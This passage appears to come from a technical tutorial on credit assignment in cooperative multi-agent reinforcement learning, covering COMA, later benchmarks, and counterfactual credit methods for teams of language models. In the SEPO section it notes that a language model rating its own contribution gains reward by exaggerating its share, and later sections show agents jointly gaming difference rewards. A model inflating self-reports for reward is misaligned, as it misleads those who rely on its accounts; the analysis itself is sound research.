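COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of agent i's actions, so a single pass through the network gives every value in the formula. A critic with one output for every joint action would be impractical. With five agents and ten actions each, it would need 100,000 outputs, while COMA's critic needs ten.

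Suppose a robot near a doorway can go through, wait or turn back, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its teammate is delivering a load, and the critic values the robot's three actions at 10, 6 and 2. The baseline is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2 = 7.2$$

so the advantages are 2.8, −1.2 and −5.2.

Now suppose the teammate is equally likely to drop its load. Dropping it would lower all three values and the counterfactual baseline by 8, so the advantages would not change. V(s) is 3.2 in both cases because it averages over the teammate's actions.

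| Robot's action | Counterfactual advantage | Advantage over V(s) if the teammate delivers | Advantage over V(s) if the teammate drops its load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go through | 2.8 | 6.8 | −1.2 |
| Wait | −1.2 | 2.8 | −5.2 |
| Turn back | −5.2 | −1.2 | −9.2 |

With V(s) as the baseline, the robot gets credit for waiting when its teammate delivers and blame for going through when its teammate drops the load. The two columns average to the counterfactual advantages, so both baselines give gradient estimates that are correct on average, but the counterfactual baseline's estimates are less noisy.

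### Why the objective remains the team's

Fix the state, agent i's history and the other agents' actions. The baseline b is then the same number whichever action agent i takes. Its average contribution to agent i's gradient is, apart from the minus sign,

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a)\,b = b\sum_a \nabla\pi_i(a) = b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_i(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total.

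So on average, each agent follows the same gradient as it would with the plain team return. The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate, as long as each agent draws its action independently given its history and the baseline does not depend on that action.

Foerster and colleagues also point out that the agents' gradients together form the gradient of the team's return with respect to all the agents' parameters. Alignment only covers changes by one agent at a time, but with exact gradients, G rises even when all the agents update at once, if the updates are small enough. Large simultaneous updates can still interfere with each other.

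#### The same formula as the aristocrat utility

COMA's advantage has the same form as the aristocrat utility, so it also averages zero under every policy. COMA holds the advantages fixed while it computes an update, instead of maximising that average, and recalculates them for the new policy afterwards. This avoids circularity even though the baseline depends on the policy. For example, if an update moves 0.01 of probability from turning back to going through, the expected return rises by 0.01 × (10 − 2) = 0.08, and the fixed advantages give the same increase, 0.01 × (2.8 + 5.2) = 0.08.

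#### The machine that needs repair

COMA also avoids the failure in the repair example, where per-step difference rewards taught agent 1 to leave a machine broken. The critic estimates the whole future return, so its estimates at step 1 are 10 for repairing the machine and 4 for leaving it broken, assuming agent 1 always helps afterwards. If both actions are equally probable, the baseline is 7 and the advantages are 3 and −3, so the agent learns to repair the machine.

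COMA also subtracts a baseline at step 2, and that baseline is higher if the machine works, but it affects only the update for the action at step 2. The credit for the repair still includes the team's full reward from step 2, whereas Dr.Reinforce subtracts the later averages from that credit.

### What the convergence lemma promises

Foerster and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the gradient of the team's return comes arbitrarily close to zero during training. They take this result and its assumptions from the theory of single-agent actor-critic methods. The policy must be differentiable, and both the policy and the critic must update slowly enough, with the policy updating much more slowly than the critic. The critic must also have a form compatible with the policy, so that its approximation errors don't distort the gradient.

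The lemma also assumes that the critic learns from complete observed returns. In their experiments, Foerster and colleagues trained the critic on a mixture of observed rewards and its own predictions, so the lemma doesn't strictly cover those experiments.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the result is only a local optimum. A small game in Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, shows how agents get stuck in one.

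| Team reward | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 picks A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

If both agents pick B, they earn 7. They could earn 11 if both switched actions, but if only one makes the switch, the team gets −30. Over 25 rounds, the best possible total is 275. COMA averaged 185 over five runs, while four other policy-gradient methods ended at exactly 175, which is 7 per round. At least one COMA run must therefore have reached the better outcome some of the time. In a related game with a penalty of 25 or more for a mismatch, all nine algorithms tested earned about 50 out of a possible 250.

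A counterfactual baseline can't remove such traps. It gives each agent a clearer estimate of what happens if that agent alone changes its action, and here that estimate correctly shows that each agent does better to stay.

### The StarCraft results of 2017

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The team earned reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning, and lost reward for taking damage. Each agent could observe only what was within firing range. StarCraft has no way to replay a moment with one action changed, so ordinary difference rewards couldn't be used.

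The table shows average win rates in per cent over 35 trials. The "Q − V" version replaces the counterfactual baseline with an ordinary value baseline, and the critic in the "V only" version estimates only the value of the state. Under the hand-written rule, units run into range and attack one enemy at a time.

| Units on each side | COMA | Q − V | V only | Hand-written rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
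| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 67 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 65 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 36 | 63 |

COMA beat both alternatives on all four maps, although its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of Q − V on three. COMA lost to the hand-written rule on the hardest map.

The comparison with Q − V is the best evidence for COMA's baseline itself, because both methods use the same architecture and training scheme for the policies. But part of the gain may have a simpler cause, because COMA takes both terms from the same critic, so an error that affects all of an agent's actions equally cancels, whereas Q − V takes them from separate estimates, whose errors don't cancel.

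Foerster and colleagues also found that COMA trained more stably than the version with only V. They attribute this to COMA's gradient, which shrinks as a policy settles on one action because the baseline then almost equals that action's value, whatever the other agents do.

### Later benchmarks

COMA later lost its lead. Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five runs each, and tuned every algorithm's settings for each type of task. Two of the algorithms are especially useful to compare with COMA.

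MAA2C has a centralised critic that estimates only the value of the state, much like the "V only" method that COMA outperformed in 2017. MAPPO has the same kind of critic, and neither method separates one agent's contribution from another's. Unlike MAA2C, MAPPO limits how far each update can change the probability of an action, which makes it safe to reuse each batch of experience for several updates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that MAPPO matched more complicated methods on four benchmarks with minimal tuning.

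Here are some of the returns, where higher is better:

| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent directs another to a landmark | −30.4 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| StarCraft, map "3s5z" | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| StarCraft, map "3s_vs_5z" | 3.2 | 6.7 | 18.2 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 food items | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |

COMA scored lower than MAA2C on all 19 tasks outside the six small matrix games, and came close to the best method only on "3s5z". Independent agents whose critics used only their own observations achieved a return of 26.3 in the warehouse, which was also much better than COMA.

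Papoudakis and colleagues found very high variance in COMA's counterfactual advantages. They also suspect that critics that take all agents' actions as input need more frequent rewards to learn. In the warehouse task, robots receive a reward only when they complete a delivery, and every method that learned action values failed, while the methods that learned only state values succeeded. A plausible reason is that a state's value is a single number, while COMA's critic has to learn how that number changes with each agent's action.

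*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a more favourable result. It proposes MA-POCA, a related method for teams whose members can die or join during an episode. On ordinary cooperative tasks, COMA and MA-POCA both beat PPO, the single-agent method behind MAPPO, and MA-POCA did about as well as COMA or slightly better. MA-POCA did much better than COMA when the team's membership changed. But the comparison was with single-agent PPO, so it doesn't contradict the finding that MAPPO does better than COMA.

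### How much noise the baseline leaves

The high variance is surprising at first, since the baseline exists to reduce variance. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much it can help. They compared centralised critics with a critic that takes only the agent's own action as input and gives the exact average over everyone else's actions. The extra variance in agent i's gradient is at most

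$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\varepsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2} \ \text{ without a baseline, and } \ \frac{(\varepsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2} \ \text{ with COMA's.}$$

Here n is the number of agents, ε is the largest advantage that any agent's action can have, and B is the largest possible size of the gradient of log π. COMA's baseline removes the factor n − 1, so the limit is 100 times lower with 101 agents but unchanged with two.

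This helps explain the benchmark results. The tasks had between two and ten agents, so there was less noise from teammates to remove than in a bar with 168 customers. The theorem also assumes that the critic's values are exact, and a critic's errors add noise.

#### A baseline with less variance

COMA's baseline still leaves noise from the agent's own choice of action. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where the critic's values are 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, so the advantages are −9.7, −10.7 and 88.3, and the third action, which the agent chooses 10% of the time, produces a very large update.

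The baseline with the lowest possible variance gives more weight to rare actions:

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i(a)\rVert^2\,Q(s,a,a_{-i})}{\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i(a)\rVert^2}$$

The gradient of log π is large for rare actions, so an error of a given size does more damage after a rare action than after a common one. In practice, Kuba and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, because the full gradient can have around 10,000 components.

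In the example, the weights become 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, and the baseline rises to about 43.7. The variance is 673, compared with 1,015 for COMA's baseline. By the same formula, it would be about 1,320 with no baseline. All three choices give the same average gradient, because none of the baselines depends on the action taken.

Kuba and colleagues added this baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent version of PPO, and report that both performed better and trained more stably. With PPO, the baseline reduced fluctuations in the gradient's size by two thirds on one StarCraft map, but by only 9% when six agents each controlled part of a simulated robot's body.

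### When the critic is wrong

The proof that the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged does not cover the other term, the critic's value for the action the agent took. If that value is wrong, the average gradient can be wrong too.

#### Actions the agent rarely tries

A critic learns from what the agents do, so its value estimates are least reliable for actions they rarely take. Suppose the robot at the doorway now goes through 90% of the time, waits 9% of the time and turns back 1% of the time. The critic still values these actions at 10, 6 and 2. But the other robots have since changed their behaviour, and turning back is now worth 20 because it clears the corridor for them.

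The baseline is 9.56, so when the robot does turn back, the advantage is 2 − 9.56 = −7.56, whereas correct values would give 20 − 9.74 = 10.26. Because the advantage is negative, COMA makes the best action even rarer, and the critic gets even fewer samples for correcting its estimate.

The opposite error tends to correct itself. If the critic overestimates the value of turning back, the robot turns back more often, and the critic is soon trained on returns lower than its estimate.

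COMA is partly protected against the first kind of error because Foerster and colleagues kept every action's probability above a minimum. This minimum fell during training, ending at 0.2% per action when there were ten actions, so an action could still become too rare for the critic to learn much about it.

Errors in the baseline are less serious. If the critic valued turning back at 30 early on, when the robot did so 20% of the time, the baseline would be 12.8 instead of 7.2. Going through would then have an advantage of −2.8 instead of 2.8, although it was the right choice. But this effect cancels out across all the robot's actions. If the algorithm used the observed return for the action taken and the critic only for the baseline, the critic's errors would cause noise but no bias. Observed returns are noisier than the critic's estimates, though.

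The problem gets worse with more agents, because the critic has to estimate the value of joint actions. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions, so the critic must extrapolate nearly every counterfactual value from other joint actions. In this setting, Moghaddasi's critics predicted returns well but got the size of individual credit wrong by a factor of nine or more.

Huang points out that with continuous actions, the critic may have had little training on the alternative actions it evaluates. Poor estimates for these actions can add a lot of noise to the baseline, even when they don't bias the gradient.

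#### Critics that take only the state as input

A different error arises when agents can't observe the full state. COMA's formula uses a critic based on the true state, while each policy depends on what its agent has observed so far. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this incorrect and says the resulting policies can be arbitrarily bad.

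In his example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agents can open a door or listen for the tiger, but what they hear is sometimes wrong. Agents that have heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row are in a much better position than agents that have just arrived. A critic that takes only the state as input gives both situations the same value, because the tiger is in the same place. Listening then appears to achieve nothing, so the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

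More training data wouldn't help, because the critic's input is missing necessary information. Giving the critic the agents' histories as well as the state fixes this. Amato reports that such critics are unbiased and often perform best, but that state-only critics can still work well when agents can observe nearly everything, as in the common StarCraft benchmark.

According to Amato, centralised and separate critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions. In practice, a centralised critic handles changes in the other agents' policies better, but it makes the updates noisier because they average over the other agents' actions.

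### COMA-type methods in 2025 and 2026

Amato describes COMA as very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. Researchers still include it in comparisons. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested it alongside ten other algorithms, using the default settings from the software that Papoudakis and colleagues released. Such results show how COMA performs with default settings, but they are weaker evidence of how well it could perform with careful tuning.

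Researchers still use the counterfactual comparison. Huang's driving method compares against a past action instead of an average over actions, and others have applied the comparison to messages between language models. In Huang's tests with two cars and one obstacle, cars collided in 86% of episodes under COMA and 77% under MAPPO. Huang attributes the high collision rates to both methods learning only from fresh experience, which they use inefficiently. MAPPO has no counterfactual baseline, so the baseline is unlikely to be the main reason for COMA's failure in these tests.

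A designer choosing between COMA and MAPPO today has good reason to start with MAPPO. Both aim to maximize the team's return, so the choice affects how reliably the agents learn. On the benchmarks, MAPPO's simpler critic has usually helped more than COMA's individual credit assignment. The case for a counterfactual baseline is strongest in large teams with frequent rewards, where teammates cause most of the noise and the critic has enough data to learn what each agent contributes.

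## Credit for messages and roles in teams of language models

When language models communicate only in text, a designer can often measure credit directly by restoring the conversation up to some point, changing one message and letting the team continue. Each measurement takes extra runs. COMA needs a critic because nobody can rewind a StarCraft battle to see what would have happened if one unit had held its fire.

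In other ways, credit is harder to assign in these teams. Each action is a whole message. COMA can average over all three actions of a robot at a doorway, but a planner has too many possible messages to list, so the designer has to work with samples.

The set of agents can also change during a run. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes systems in which an orchestrator (a model that divides up the work) creates sub-agents as needed and gives each its own role and tools. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), the same sub-agent can browse the web in one assignment and review other agents' work in the next, so credit for a role is not always credit for one agent.

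Often only the final answer gets a score. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, runs with tools routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The simplest method gives every message in a run the same score, so a useless message gets full credit whenever the team succeeds.

### Three things to compare a message with

Suppose a team answers a question correctly 80% of the time after plan A, 60% of the time after plan B, and 70% of the time with no plan. Both plans come from the same planner, whose plans lead to correct answers 50% of the time on average.

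| | Success rate | Credit against resampled plans | Credit against no plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 80% | +30 points | +10 points |
| Plan B | 60% | +10 points | −10 points |
| Average plan | 50% | 0 | −20 points |

Resampling the message compares a plan with what the same model would usually write at that point, while deleting the message compares it with sending nothing. Plan A scores 20 points above plan B under both methods, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the plan being judged. Both methods therefore still optimise the team objective, as long as each credit is used to update only the message it belongs to. If an agent instead maximised the sum of its credits over several messages, it could gain by lowering the baselines for its later messages, as in the repair example.

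Like the aristocrat utility, resampled credit averages zero for any planner, so a designer can't use it to judge whether the team needs one. The designer can use credit against silence instead. It averages −20 points here, so the team would currently do better without the planner.

Deleting an agent and all its messages measures what its presence is worth to the team. If the designer re-runs the rest of the team without the agent, the agent's reward stays aligned with the team objective. Blanking out the agent's messages but keeping what the others wrote afterwards takes less computation, but it can hide a contribution. For example, if a searcher finds a date and a colleague repeats it, the date remains in the colleague's message and the searcher gets no credit. The subtracted score then depends on what the searcher wrote, so the searcher's reward is no longer guaranteed to align with the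 team objective.

### C3: resample one message and finish the run

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use resampling. Their method, C3, works as follows:

- Run the team with a fixed copy of the current model, and record everything the agents read and write.
- At a given message, draw several alternatives from the same model, given the same text.
- For each alternative, restore the conversation, insert the alternative and let the remaining agents finish. Average the final scores if there are several continuations.
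- Subtract the average score of the other alternatives. The result is the message's credit.
- Make messages with positive credit more likely and the others less likely, using the same kind of limited update as MAPPO.

Suppose a Reasoner writes two plans, and an Actor writes four answers to each. Three answers to the better plan are right, and one answer to the worse plan is right. Each plan's credit is its fraction of right answers minus the other plan's fraction, so the better plan gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the worse one gets −0.5. For each answer, C3 subtracts the average score of the other three answers to the same plan. A right answer therefore gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 after the better plan and 1 − 0 = 1 after the worse one, which gave the Actor less help.

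The credit is correct on average only if the restored text contains everything that affects the rest of the run. The designer can resample random tool results, but a database that an agent has changed must go back to its earlier state.

Logs without replays can be much more misleading. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that it may be impossible to tell from such logs even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose an agent calls a backup tool exactly when there is a hidden fault, which is half the time, and every run succeeds. The tool might rescue runs with the fault and be harmless otherwise, or the fault might be harmless and the tool might ruin runs without it. The logs would look the same in both cases, but compared with never calling the tool, always calling it would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second.

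#### Results on maths problems

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, to play both the Reasoner and the Actor. They compared C3 with MAPPO and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. All three methods used eight finished runs per problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, under two limits on message length.

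| Method | Up to 512 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens | Training tokens, longer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | not reported | 88.5 | none |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 120 million |

With the shorter limit, C3 beat the uniform score by 8.3 points over five training runs (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 9.1). Its leads on three other maths benchmarks were not statistically significant, though the untrained model was already close to the maximum on two of them.

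With the longer limit, C3 led by only half a point on MATH500, with one training run per method. (MAGRPO's score comes from before its training became unstable; its final model scored 1.9.) The untrained model with the longer limit also scored higher than any model trained with the shorter one. Much of the 8-point gain may therefore come from learning to fit the work into 512 tokens.

C3 needed no extra runs here. Two plans with four answers each take ten messages, whereas eight separate runs of two agents take 16. Longer chains need more computation. In a chain of ten messages, four alternatives for each message and four continuations for each alternative would take 160 continuations.

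The credit can also become useless in a long chain of agents even though it is correct on average. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for a team's opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. The rank correlation fell from 0.64 with two agents to 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The first of the ten agents only restates the problem, so its alternative messages are about equally good.

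For the two-agent team, C3's rankings, which used four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations per alternative. This is close to the correlation of 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on C3's data reached only 0.29. Like Moghaddasi's wildfire critics, it learned to predict scores but did not reliably assign credit to individual actions.

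### How many replays an effect needs

Suppose a software team succeeds 80% of the time with a particular message from its planner and 50% of the time with resampled ones. It succeeds 80% of the time with its tester and 78% without. If the designer replays each condition n times, and the success rates are p and q, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For the planner, ten replays of each condition give a standard error of 0.20. The expected difference of 0.30 is 1.5 standard errors, which suggests an effect but doesn't establish it. Ten replays of each condition would show a tie or a better result for the resampled messages about one time in nine. The expected difference reaches two standard errors at 19 replays of each condition.

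The tester's effect is 15 times smaller. For 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.01, so

$$n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.78 \times 0.22}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}300$$

If a replay from the planner's message costs 10 cents and a replay from the tester's costs 3 cents because less work follows it, measuring the planner's message costs about $4 and measuring the tester's costs about $200.

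Training can work without a conclusive result from every comparison, since small, noisy credits can add up over thousands of updates. But a designer deciding whether to keep the tester needs the larger number of replays.

### CCPO: answer again without the Thinker

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) delete a message instead. In their teams, a Thinker writes reasoning that a Solver uses to answer a maths problem. Their method, CCPO, runs the team four times on each problem and, for each run, also has the Solver answer alone. The Thinker's raw credit is the joint score minus the solo score. CCPO then rescales this credit and compares it across the four runs.

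The solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its score leaves the Thinker's average gradient unchanged. Li and colleagues prove this and show that the subtraction can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing. But their main training algorithm, GRPO, already subtracts the average reward of the four runs on a problem. Compared with that, subtracting a separate solo score for each run adds noise.

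Suppose all four joint answers are right. With a shared reward, GRPO makes no update, because no plan did better than another. If the Solver happens to fail only the third of its four solo runs, CCPO credits the third plan and penalises the other three, although all four worked. When the joint and solo success rates are similar, subtracting a single solo score gives a signal with roughly twice the variance of the raw reward.

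CCPO can't remove the Solver, because no agent would then give an answer. The Solver's reward instead mixes its joint and solo scores, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has helped in the past. If this reward also trains the solo answers, the Solver partly learns an objective other than the team's. If it trains only the joint answers, the solo score only adds noise.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on MATH500 after training with GRPO.

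| Model | Parameters | Shared reward | CCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and chance can easily move a score on 500 questions by two points. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On the AMC23 competition problems, CCPO scored 15 points higher than the shared reward with the smallest model but 12.5 points lower with the 7-billion-parameter model. CCPO also used more computation, because it generated one solo answer for every two-message run, which is 50% more messages. These results are weak evidence that the counterfactual itself helped.

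A simpler test supports keeping the Thinker. When Li and colleagues removed it from three trained teams, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

### A Shapley method that removes one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a method called SHARP to teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers use tools to complete them. One model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward combines the shared score for the final answer, a credit for its own contribution, and a score for valid tool calls.

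A worker's credit is the team's score minus the score with that worker masked out. The paper presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, but it is a difference reward, because it uses only the comparison with the full team. If two workers find the same fact, neither therefore gets credit for it.

The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a weight. This can favour fragile plans. Suppose plan A gives two workers the same task, and the team always succeeds, even if one of them is removed. Each worker's credit is then 0, and so is the planner's. Plan B needs both workers, and the team succeeds 70% of the time. Each worker gets a credit of 1 whenever the team succeeds, so the planner's credit averages 0.7 times its weight. Plan B gives the planner more in total if that weight is more than 3/7 of the weight on the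 shared score.

On four benchmarks of multi-step questions and web research, SHARP averaged 32.6 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. MATPO, which gives the same final score to the planner and the workers, averaged 30.8. On one benchmark, SHARP's lead over MATPO grew from 0.8 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. The separate reward for valid tool calls may account for some of the gain.

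SHARP needs an extra evaluation for every sub-agent in every run, although most sub-agents don't change the outcome. Even after training, 13% of sub-agents had positive credit and 4% had negative, which leaves about 83% with none.

### Credit for the orchestrator

An orchestrator decides when to create sub-agents, which agent gets each task, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 works and found no explicit reinforcement learning method for deciding when to stop. Of those works, only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for messages.

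Suppose an orchestrator creates five sub-agents and one of them finds the answer. A uniform score gives full credit to the decision to create all five. With resampling, the designer can treat "create five sub-agents" as a message, replace it with alternatives such as "create one", and let each run finish. The runs don't need to contain the same agents, because the credit belongs to the decision. SHARP, by contrast, compares each worker's reward with the same worker's rewards in other runs, which is hard if every run has a different set of workers. With either method, G has to penalize computation if the orchestrator is to learn not to create unnecessary sub-agents.

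Zhang's clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot trained its system of sub-agents with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang treats these as the company's own figures, not independently reproduced results. Removing 100 sub-agents one at a time would take 100 extra evaluations per run, so exact credit for each would require a lot of compute.

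A designer can avoid dividing the credit by training only one part of the team. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search sub-agent that finds documents for a fixed model. The sub-agent's reward is the model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with documents from a simple search. This is a difference reward with a fixed default, so it is aligned with the model's accuracy. A designer could also train an orchestrator and keep its sub-agents fixed. Changes in the team's average score would then come from the orchestrator, but the sub-agents couldn't learn to work with it better.

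### Credit written by language models

A language model can also assign credit by giving its opinion. Li and colleagues tested SEPO, in which the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. A separate check of the final answer gives both agents a reward of +1 or −1, and the ratings change each agent's reward by less than 0.2, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. The agent with the larger share of the ratings gets more credit for a right answer and more blame for a wrong one.

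A model still has a reason to exaggerate if training also covers the text in which it gives its ratings. If it raises its share by 0.1 compared with its other runs, it gains 0.02 when the answer is right and loses 0.02 when it is wrong. With a success rate of 80%, the average gain is 0.012, whether or not the model contributed more.

Li and colleagues judged the ratings by the accuracy of the trained teams, and the results were mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SEPO matched the shared reward on MATH500 and beat it by 2.5 points on AMC23. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEPO beat the shared reward by 1.4 points on MATH500 but fell 7.5 points short of it on AMC23.

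In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, a language model instead assigns credit to other learners, such as agents in a grid world. It compares the situations before and after a move from one agent's point of view, on the assumption that the teammate will act as well as possible. A neural network learns a score σ for each situation from these comparisons, so that the probability of preferring the new situation s′ to the old one s is

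$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sigma(s')-\sigma(s))}}$$

The agent's reward is the change in its score. Asking the language model the same question several times shows whether its answers are consistent. If it picks s′ in 90% of its answers, the reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. If its answers are split evenly, the reward is 0, so inconsistent answers do little harm. But repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

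The formula also has an exception. An agent that stays still gets a reward of 0, even if a teammate's move changes the agent's score, so the rewards may not cancel over an episode as potential-based rewards should. Suppose opening a door raises an agent's score by 2. If a teammate closes the door while the agent stands still, the agent loses nothing, and it can open the door again for another 2.

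The paper reports faster learning and higher returns than with established methods, even when smaller language models provided the rankings. These results are evidence that the rewards were useful in those tasks, but they don't show that the language model credited individual moves correctly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats a model's judgements as proxies for credit until someone has compared them with actual replays. For text-based teams, a designer can make this comparison by replaying a sample of the rated messages, much as Chen and colleagues tested their critic.

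## When agents gain together at the team's expense

Alignment guarantees nothing about joint deviations, in which two or more agents change their behaviour at once. Under difference rewards, all the deviating agents can earn more while the team does worse.

### Two robots and a crate

Suppose each of two warehouse robots can idle, restock shelves or carry a crate. One robot can do nearly all the restocking alone. Carrying the crate takes both, and a robot that tries to move it alone blocks the aisle for the other.

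| G | Robot 2 idles | Robot 2 restocks | Robot 2 carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 idles | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Robot 1 restocks | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Robot 1 carries | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The team does best when both robots restock. If both restock or both carry, neither robot can raise G by changing only its own action, so both outcomes are equilibria under any aligned reward. With idling as the default action, the difference rewards are as follows.

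| Rewards of robots 1 and 2 | Robot 2 idles | Robot 2 restocks | Robot 2 carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 idles | 0, 0 | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1 restocks | 9, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, −5 |
| Robot 1 carries | 0, 0 | −5, 4 | 5, 5 |

If both restock, each earns 10 − 9 = 1, because the other robot alone would still score 9. If both carry, each earns 5 − 0 = 5. Both robots therefore prefer the equilibrium that halves G, whereas under the team reward both would prefer restocking.

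Alignment holds at each step from one equilibrium to the other. If robot 1 switches from restocking to the crate, its reward falls by 6, from 1 to −5, and G also falls by 6. If robot 2 follows, its reward rises by 1, and so does G. But robot 2's switch also raises robot 1's reward by 10, because the team would now achieve nothing without robot 1. The alignment condition doesn't limit this side effect.

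### Why the subtraction fails for groups

When a group changes the joint action from a to a′, the difference reward of a member i changes by

$$\Delta D_i = \big[G(a')-G(a)\big] - \big[G(c_i,a'_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

The second bracket is zero if only agent i changes, but it can be nonzero if other members change too. A change that lowers G still benefits every member if, for each of them, what the team could achieve without that member falls by more than G does. When both robots switch to the crate, G falls by 5, but what either could achieve without the other falls by 9, so each gains 4.

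Such gains are possible because difference rewards don't have to add up to G. They add up to 2 when both robots restock and to 10 when both carry. An agent earns more when others couldn't cover for it, so agents can all earn more by choosing tasks that make each of them irreplaceable. In the repair example, one agent made itself indispensable over time, whereas here two agents make each other indispensable in a single step.

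Under the team reward, every agent receives G, so any group that raises its members' rewards also raises G. When Wolpert and colleagues defined alignment in 1999, they pointed out that the definition doesn't cover changes by more than one separately rewarded group of agents at once.

The choice of default doesn't matter for alignment, but it does matter for joint deviations:

| Default | Reward if both restock | Reward if both carry |
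| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 1 | 5 |
| Restock | 0 | 1 |
| Carry | 6 | 0 |
| Aristocrat utility, all actions equally likely | 2.33 | 2 |

Making carrying the default action removes the robots' incentive to switch together, but the designer has to know in advance which task they should avoid. The aristocrat utility also favours restocking here, but only slightly, and the margin shrinks towards zero as each robot settles on one action.

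### A cartel at the bar

The bar problem with 168 agents also has profitable joint deviations. In the best arrangement, six agents attend each quiet night, and each earns v(6) − v(5) = 0.034. Suppose the six regulars of one night agree that only two of them will attend each week, while the other four go to the written-off night and earn almost nothing. The two who attend earn 0.587 each. If the six take turns, their average reward rises from 0.034 to 0.196, while G falls by 0.77.

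Cartels work in a similar way. A difference reward at the bar equals the value the last visitor adds, much as a market price reflects what the last unit sold is worth to its buyer. Sellers who agree to supply less can raise the price of everything they still sell.

But any of the bar's other customers on the written-off night would earn 0.387 by taking one of the empty places, and this would raise G by the same amount. The four regulars who stay away have the same incentive. Aligned rewards give every agent, inside or outside the group, a reason to repair any damage it can fix alone. A joint deviation is therefore most likely to last if no single agent can undo any of the harm, as when both robots carry the crate.

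### The same weakness in auctions and votes

Economists studied this problem in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism in the 1970s. Participants report how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others.

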